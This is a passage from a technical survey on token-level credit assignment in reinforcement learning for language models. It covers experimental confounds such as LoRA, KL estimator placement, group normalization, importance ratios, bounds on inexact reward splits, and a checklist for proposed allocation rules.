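Researchers often save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added matrices, the adapter. Lafuente-Mercado argued in June 2026 that this can spoil comparisons between token weights. A small adapter barely changes the model's output probabilities, so surprisal and entropy mostly reflect the frozen model, and the divergence between the trained and original models is close to zero at every token. Dividing these near-zero divergences by their sum gives either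 nearly uniform weights, if a small constant added to each one dominates, or weights concentrated on a few arbitrary tokens. If such weights show no benefit under LoRA, the cause may therefore be LoRA itself.

Lafuente-Mercado's alternative, ARCA, weights each token by how far the adapter moves the model's last internal state. To compare the rules, he trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH for 100 steps with one seed, and tested it on 200 problems. The effective share is $1/(T\sum_t w_t^2)$, which is 1 for uniform weights and $1/T$ when one token has all the weight:

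| Weights | Effective share of tokens | Correct, one attempt | Correct at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Surprisal | 0.052 | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Drop in entropy | 0.073 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Divergence from the original model | 0.055 | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| ARCA | 0.334 | 59.0% | 68.0% |

In a 500-token response, surprisal weights are as concentrated as equal weights on 26 tokens. But this doesn't show that LoRA is responsible. Language models are nearly certain of most tokens they write, so surprisal would probably be concentrated under full fine-tuning too, and all seven runs used LoRA, which leaves no comparison. The argument is also hard to refute, because it counts both uniform and concentrated weights as degenerate. Yet uniform weights gave the best accuracy on one attempt, and the highly concentrated entropy weights gave the best result over four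 attempts, though they beat uniform weights by only five problems.

The warning about confounding still holds, and the same experiment shows another kind of confounding. The weights always sum to 1, but if token gradients were equally large and unrelated, an effective share of 0.052 would make one response's update about 4.4 times as long as it would be with uniform weights. The AdamW optimizer largely cancels a constant difference in scale, but it cannot remove the extra noise from relying on fewer tokens. ITPO's comparison avoids the LoRA problem because Wang and colleagues trained all the model's parameters.

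### How often papers control their comparisons

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments. The papers are not a random sample, so the counts describe only this set:

| Practice | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that gives one score per response or trajectory | 40 |
| Test that removes or changes the credit rule | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for the methods compared | 19 fully, 21 partly |
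| Added cost of the credit rule in numbers | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Many papers isolate the credit rule, but far fewer match the budget or repeat the training. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the other 27. Seven more papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures the noise in a test score but not the variation between training runs.

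The audit records whether a paper includes a test, but not how good the test is. A test that removes a credit rule usually also removes the extra information and computation the rule uses, so it can show that all of these together help without showing that the allocation itself does. Zhang's separate list of methods also wrongly gives MATH as the main benchmark for RED and SCAR, whose main experiments used dialogue and other general text.

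### A faster start and a worse end

Most of these experiments stop after a few hundred steps, and a rule that changes the best response can still win over that period. Suppose a model can give three responses:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Reward under the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Best | 1% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose also that each step multiplies a response's probability by $e^{0.02\,r}$, where $r$ is its reward under the rule in use, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After 200 steps, the expected original reward is 0.74 with the original rule and 0.84 with the altered one. After 1,000 steps, it is 0.95 with the original rule and 0.90 with the altered one, where it has stopped improving. An experiment of 200 steps would make the altered rule look better, even though it has the wrong optimum.

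The early lead also depends on the learning rate. With a 30% higher learning rate, the original rule reaches 0.85 after 200 steps, slightly above the altered rule. Using the same learning rate for every rule can therefore determine which one does better, even though it looks like a fair control.

A rule that keeps the optimum can also fail to help, as the random shares in ITPO's comparison usually failed to. Results over a short run, good or poor, are therefore weak evidence about whether a theorem holds.

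### Separating direction from noise

An allocation rule can help by making updates less noisy or by changing their average. Experimenters could distinguish these effects by varying the batch size, because larger batches reduce noise but don't remove a shift in the average update. They could train with broadcasting and with the new rule at several batch sizes, using the same number of updates and tuning the learning rate separately for each combination. If the new rule's lead vanishes in large batches, it came from less noise. If the lead persists, the rule has changed the average update.

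A second test would look for reversals without any training. From a fixed prefix, the experimenter samples 100 responses after each of two candidate tokens and applies the rule to every response. If 60% of the responses succeed after one token and 40% after the other, the difference is about 2.9 standard errors, enough to establish which token is better. The rule should give that token the higher average signal. Zhang warns that feeding a prefix back into a model is not the same as resuming it from its exact earlier state, so some comparisons should use the same token for both candidates to measure that noise.

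The training runs also need a control to test whether the information in the rule's scores matters. One group would use the rule's scores unchanged, and another would use scores from the same positions in a different response to the same prompt. Shuffling scores within a response, as Hu and colleagues did for DATC, would both mismatch scores and tokens and make prefix-only scores depend on later text.

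To test whether a rule changes where training ends, the runs must continue until the reward stops rising. Half of them would then switch to broadcasting with the original reward, while the others continue unchanged. If the reward then rises only in the runs that switched, the rule was probably keeping the model at a worse policy. Every group needs the same model, data and total computation, including any extra sampling or judging. The comparison should cover both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

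Such an experiment would need about 35 runs per rule to detect a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time, assuming a standard deviation of 3 points across repeated runs, which is roughly what the token-level runs on ALFWorld had. That is realistic for small models, but not for the long training runs that motivated finer credit assignment.

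## What a proof covering real training would need

For text, there is a complete proof that the average update is the exact gradient of the expected reward if the split is prefix-only and sum-preserving, and the trainer uses fresh samples, no discounting and each token's full reward-to-go. A real run breaks several of these conditions at once. A few lines of algebra close some of the resulting gaps, but others would need new theorems, or measurements that researchers rarely make.

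### The KL penalty

Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ minus its KL penalty. A split changes the reward but not the penalty. If the token rewards of every response add up to $R(y) + c$, then $J_\beta(\pi)$ rises by $c$ for every policy, so the policy that maximizes it stays the same. If the split is also prefix-only, the reward-to-go argument applies to the token rewards and the per-token KL penalties together.

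This assumes that the trainer follows the gradient of $J_\beta$, and many trainers don't. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two ways to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let $u$ be the reference model's probability for the written token divided by the policy's. The K1 estimate is $-\log u$. The K3 estimate is $u - 1 - \log u$, which is never negative and usually less noisy. Both have the right average, but their gradients depend on whether the trainer subtracts the estimate from the reward or differentiates it as part of the loss. The middle column below follows from differentiating each version at a single prefix, and the last column gives the researchers' results from training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics:

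| Estimate and placement | What the average update reduces | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL from policy to reference, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing, because the average is zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL from policy to reference, minus KL from reference to policy | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | KL from reference to policy | Stable |

The third row may explain the collapse. When the model is close to the reference model, the two divergences nearly cancel, so the penalty has little effect. Further away, the subtracted divergence rewards the model for giving almost no probability to some of the reference model's tokens.

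K3 in the loss also ignores how a token affects later KL penalties. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the correct update for a token includes the KL penalties on all later tokens. In the two-token example with a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.5$, the best penalized policy writes A 62% of the time and follows it with C 83% of the time. Training with K3 in the loss settles at 65% and 78%. A theorem about a run with a KL penalty therefore has to specify the estimator and where it is applied, as well as $\beta$.

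### Potentials that change during training

Zhang and colleagues advise freezing their length predictor during training, but for policy gradients most of the shaping guarantee still holds without this. If the trainer refits the potential only between batches, the token rewards of every response still add up to $R$ plus a constant for that prompt and batch, and they are still prefix-only. The average update is then exact in every batch, even if the potential never converges.

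However, the potential must not be fitted to the same responses it scores. Suppose the potential of a prefix is the average reward of the responses in the batch that start with it. Most long prefixes occur in only one response, so their potential equals that response's reward. The reward-to-go is then zero, and the model learns nothing about the later tokens. Fitting the potential to earlier batches avoids this.

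With $\lambda$ below 1, a value network adds a delay when the potential is refit, because a network trained on the old shaped rewards is wrong by exactly the change in the potential. In the two-token example at the uniform policy with $\lambda = 0$, a refit that raises B's potential by more than 0.1 relative to A's reverses the first token's update until the network has been trained on the new shaped rewards.

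Refitting the reward model is a bigger change because it alters $R$ itself. Each version of $R$ can have a different best policy, whether or not the trainer splits the reward among tokens.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) scores the steps of a mathematical proof with Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. It observes that the rewards along any one trajectory have the form of changes in a potential. This is true of any rewards, since the running total can serve as the potential. Preserving the optimal policy requires a single potential that works for every trajectory, and the paper makes no formal claim that its procedure preserves that policy.

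### Discounting and predicted values

For PPO's advantage estimates, a simple bound is available. Let $e(h)$ be the value network's error at prefix $h$, with no error once the response is complete. Without discounting, the average advantage estimate for a token is its true advantage plus

$$-e(h_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\, \mathbb{E}\big[e(h_{t+1+k})\big].$$

The first term is the same for every candidate token. The sum is a weighted combination of later errors, with weights that total less than 1. So if no error is larger than $\varepsilon$, PPO's estimates rank two tokens correctly on average whenever their values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$.

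That guarantee is weak. Even if every error in PPO's network were below 0.05, the guarantee would cover only choices that change the probability of success by more than 10 percentage points, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the errors were often larger than 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a final reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of 0.6%, so the updates to early tokens depend almost entirely on the network. A useful theorem would need a bound on the network's error at every prefix that training is likely to reach.

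Discounting also changes the effect of the KL penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that when the discount factor is 1, penalizing the divergence at each state is equivalent to penalizing it over the whole trajectory. With a smaller discount factor, penalties on early tokens count for more than penalties on later ones, and the formula for the optimal policy under the penalty changes.

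A bonus meant to reward progress towards the end of a response can favour longer responses if its discounting doesn't match the trainer's objective. The length predictor outputs $-(1-\gamma^n)$ when exactly $n$ tokens remain. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus of $\gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$ at each token, with $\gamma = 0.99$, but doesn't discount the rewards it maximizes. If the first token settles the length and the predictor is exact from then on, a 200-token response earns 0.77 more in total bonuses than a 100-token one. Dropping the factor $\gamma$ from the bonus solves the problem.

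### Old samples, ratios and clipping

PPO and GRPO correct for samples from an older policy one token at a time. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain when this is reasonable. The exact correction is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole response. If each token's ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t,$$

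and replacing the product with the sum leads to the token-level update. The approximation drops products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$, and a long response has a great many of them. If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. With 10,000 such tokens, the product is about 22,000 and the approximation gives 11. Real ratios move in both directions and partly cancel, but the example shows that the *total* drift has to be small.

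Zheng and colleagues divide the drift into two parts. One arises because the policy changes during training, the other because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Because of the second part, even a new sample does not come exactly from the policy being trained. The discrepancy is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some groups of parameters, called experts, for each token, because the two systems may select different experts. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model of this type, the basic policy gradient with ratio correction was the most stable method when each batch was used for one update. Reusing batches required both clipping and fixing the selection of experts, and fixing the selection alters the policy being trained.

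Token-level ratios also leave the prefixes uncorrected, as Han and Hu observed. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one to remove this bias. They prove that the resulting gradient is correct if each token is assigned its exact advantage under the current policy. The proof does not cover their practical method, which gives every token the advantage of the whole response, because that advantage depends on later tokens generated by the old policy.

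For example, suppose the old policy wrote C after A 20% of the time and the current one does so 80% of the time. A is now worth 0.84, but the old responses that start with A average only 0.36. B is worth 0.5. For the first token, the cumulative ratio is the same as the token-level ratio, so correcting with either one favours B. Correcting with the ratio for the whole response favours A, which is the better choice under the current policy.

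Token rewards allow a different repair. If $\rho_{1:k}$ is the product of the first $k$ ratios and the split is prefix-only and sum-preserving, then

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \sum_{k=t}^{T} \rho_{1:k}\, r_k\Big].$$

Weighting each reward requires only the ratios up to the token that receives it, so moving reward to earlier tokens can reduce the noise from long products of ratios.

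Two splits with the same average update before clipping can have different average updates after it, because the sign of a token's credit determines which clipping limit applies, and a split can change that sign. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the squared bias of GRPO's gradient by terms that shrink to zero with the learning rate, but its analysis leaves out length normalization and modern optimizers. A general bound on the error in a token's value can be very loose. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is the sum, over all later tokens, of the average total variation distance between the two policies (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens). A distance of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a bound of 1, which is the whole range of rewards.

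### Group normalization

Subtracting the group mean only rescales the average update, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. If a prompt's responses earn 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average update in a very large group is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

This function rises with $p$, so the division doesn't change the best policy for a single prompt. But a model shares its parameters across prompts, and the division can change the tradeoff between success on one prompt and success on another. Suppose one policy solves each of two prompts 70% of the time, while another solves the first prompt every time and the second 38% of the time. The first policy averages 70% and the second 69%, but the normalized objective is higher for the second.

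Finite groups distort the trade-off less than the large-group limit does. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives the exact factor by which a group of size $G$ multiplies $\nabla p$. For groups of two or three, the factor is the same for every $p$, so training still maximizes average success. For groups of eight, it ranges from 1.86 at $p = 0.5$ to 2.65 near 0 and 1, and GRPO favors the uneven policy only if that policy solves the second prompt more than about 34% of the time, compared with 16% in the large-group limit.

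Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. They estimate that dividing by the standard deviation increases extremely easy or hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also find that in 44% of groups of eight, all the responses would get the same reward, so the group would contribute nothing to the gradient.

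When every response in a group earns the same reward, subtracting KL penalties from the reward before normalizing makes those penalties the only difference between the responses. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels the penalty coefficient $\beta$, so $\beta = 0.001$ has the same effect as $\beta = 1$. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantage from the original reward and add the KL terms afterwards.

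*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that group-based advantages are too low on very hard prompts and too high on very easy ones. In a mixed group of eight, a correct response can exceed the group mean by at most 0.875, but if the model succeeds 5% of the time, the response's true advantage is 0.95. With mean subtraction alone, this does not bias the update, because the unanimous groups, whose advantages are all zero, offset the error exactly. If a trainer replaces unanimous groups with new random prompts, hard prompts are kept less often but contribute more when they are, so their relative influence stays the same.

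Subtracting the group's mean reward is unsafe when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO then penalizes a response for raising the rewards of others. In a group of two, a bonus for being different adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human opinions on survey questions. With groups of two, GRPO increased the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected version reduced it to 0.08. An allocation rule that compares responses with one another can have the same problem, so a proof has to state whether the rewards depend on the group.

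### Shared parameters and the optimizer

An allocation rule that preserves the optimal policy is useful only if training reaches that policy. In the 2025 tutorial *Policy gradient methods for RL in general spaces*, Šiška names the lack of convexity as the main difficulty in proving convergence. One way around it is gradient dominance, a condition under which a small gradient implies a small gap to the best policy.

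The earlier example with one parameter $p$ for both choices violates this condition. The gradient of its expected reward is zero at $p \approx 0.19$, where the expected reward is 0.47, but the best policy earns 1. So no convergence theorem based on gradient dominance can cover every network with shared parameters. Even where the condition holds, learning may take too long. If only one 20-token response earns a reward and the model picks each correct token half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

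Comparing two runs is more realistic than proving that either finds the optimum. If two allocation rules have the same average update at every policy, then with plain gradient steps and a small enough learning rate, their runs follow nearly the same path over any fixed stretch of training. This holds with shared parameters too, so a prefix-only split under reward-to-go has the same end points as ordinary training, whether good or bad.

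A theorem for real training would have to include the optimizer, because adaptive optimizers weaken even this statement. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by its recent root-mean-square size, which includes the noise. In the two-token example, crediting A and B with their values makes the second token's update after A less noisy without changing its mean. With one response per batch, Adam's average step then becomes about 1.8 times as long. The rule leaves the average gradient unchanged but speeds up some parameters more than others, which can change where training ends.

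### What an inexact rule can cost

Many rules preserve the total reward only approximately. Suppose that for some constant $c$, the new objective satisfies $|J'(\pi) - c - J(\pi)| \le e$ for every policy. Let $\pi'$ be the best policy under $J'$ and $\pi^*$ the best under $J$. Then

$$J(\pi') \ge J'(\pi') - c - e \ge J'(\pi^*) - c - e \ge J(\pi^*) - 2e.$$

The new optimum loses at most $2e$ of the original expected reward. If training stops $\varepsilon$ short of the best $J'$, the loss is at most $2e + \varepsilon$.

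For text, let $D(y)$ be the amount by which the rule changes the total reward of response $y$. A policy can produce any single response with certainty, so the smallest possible $e$ is half the difference between the largest and smallest $D$. In the two-token example, subtracting 0.6 for A gives $e = 0.3$, so the loss is at most 0.6. The actual loss is 0.5. The same bound applies to a refitted reward model if $D$ is the change in each response's score.

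$e$ is hard to estimate because it depends on the extremes over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Samples can be used to estimate the average error under the current policy, but training favors responses with a high altered reward, including those whose reward the rule inflates. If the rule adds 1 to one response in a million and nothing to the others, the average error is one millionth but $e$ is 0.5.

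A strong KL penalty makes a usable bound possible. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, both before and after the change. The best penalized policies then make no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms). The loss in the penalized objective is therefore at most

$$2\,e^{1/\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[|D(y) - c|\big],$$

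and one can estimate the average by sampling from the reference model. With an average error of 0.01, the bound is 0.15 at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 440, which is useless.

### When data can identify a token's effect

The bounds above concern errors in a known quantity. Zhang asks whether the data determine that quantity at all and proves two propositions about this question.

An experiment can estimate an action's effect relative to an alternative by restoring the exact state before the action, running each action from there, and continuing both branches under the same policy, scoring and rules for randomness. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of that effect. Using the same random numbers in both branches changes the estimate's variance but does not bias it.

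The second is a counterexample for text-only records. Suppose an operator can see whether a server is in state 0 or state 1, each equally likely, and always sends the command with the matching number. The command always succeeds. The log records the command and the success but not the state. Two possible worlds fit this log:

| Server state | Command sent | Reward | Reward for the other command, world 1 | Reward for the other command, world 2 |
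|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On average, command 1 is better than command 0 by 0.5 in world 1 and worse by 0.5 in world 2. No one can determine from the log, however large it is, which world produced it.

The example depends on the operator knowing something that the text omits. A model that samples its action from the text alone chooses between the candidates by chance, so the average outcomes after each are comparable. The ordinary policy gradient therefore remains correct even when the environment has hidden state. Credit estimates can be wrong when they are learned from logs written by people or systems that had more information than the text contains, or when an agent is rerun without restoring its environment. If an agent deleted a file on its third turn and the transcript is fed back to the model in a fresh sandbox, the file still exists, so the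 estimated credit for the fourth turn applies to a different situation.

For a single response without tools, the prefix is the whole state, so only numerical details can differ, though these matter more than one might expect. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) compared continuations from a model's stored internal state with continuations from the same text fed in again. Rounding differs between the two because the order of the calculations depends on how the software batches them. Matteson used school arithmetic problems, looked at tokens where the model was unsure, and estimated each token's credit from a few continuations per candidate.

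In the main test, re-feeding the text changed the sign of the estimated credit, or moved it to or from zero, in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% when the run was repeated from the stored state. Few of these changes were full reversals, and the errors averaged about zero, so they largely spare methods that average over many tokens. They do affect methods that use a threshold to select important tokens. The sets of tokens selected from re-fed text and from stored states had an overlap of 0.68 (1 means identical), compared with 0.84 for two runs from stored states. All the disagreements disappeared with software that always performs the calculations in the same order.

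### Machine-checked proofs

An author using a proof assistant must state every premise, and missing premises have caused most of the errors in proofs about allocation rules. Existing machine-checked proofs cover related theorems. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, verified the Bellman equation and conditions under which optimal policies exist. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) proves in Lean that Q-learning, which learns action values directly, converges. *Reinforcement Learning Stack*, part of the documentation for the Lean machine-learning library TorchLean, describes similar results but notes that they do not establish "global PPO convergence".

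Machine checking can catch a missing assumption, as Yang shows in *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*. Neuroscientists often cite a convergence theorem for actor-critic learning, the family that includes PPO, without its assumption that certain quantities stay bounded. The theorem is false without that assumption, and Yang checked a corrected version in Lean.

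Writing the proofs for ABC and TAR² in Lean would also have exposed their faulty potentials. Lean would require each potential to be declared as a function from states to numbers, and it would reject both formulas before any proof began.

### A checklist for a proposed rule

Zhang proposes a card on which researchers declare the unit of credit, the state they restored, how they continued from it, and how the credit enters the update. The last item determines which theorems can apply, so it comes first here:

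| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Write out the number that multiplies each token's $g_t$ | If it is the response's total reward, a sum-preserving split has no effect; if it is a token weight, theorems about rewards do not cover the update |
| For several responses to one prompt, subtract $R$ from the sum of the token rewards | If the differences vary, the best policy may change |
| Keep a prefix and its next token, change the later text, and recompute the token's reward | If the reward changes, reward-to-go may give a biased update |
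| Inspect the potential at every kind of ending, including the length limit | If it varies, the rule favours some endings |
| Compare the discount in the rule with the learner's | A mismatch can reward length |
| List the responses used to fit the potential or value network | If they include the ones it scores, the credit may cancel |
| Write down the order of the KL penalty, normalization and clipping | A different order can mean a different objective |
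| Add up the drift between the sampling policy and the trained policy over whole responses | If the total is large, token-level ratios are unreliable |
| Compute the exact average update in the two-token example | At the uniform policy it should be 0.025 for the first token and 0.1 for the choice after A, up to one common factor |
| Repeat that calculation with other policies, unequal lengths and shared parameters | A rule can pass at one policy and fail at another |
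| For agents, confirm that each rerun restores files, servers and other hidden state | The estimated credit may have the wrong sign |
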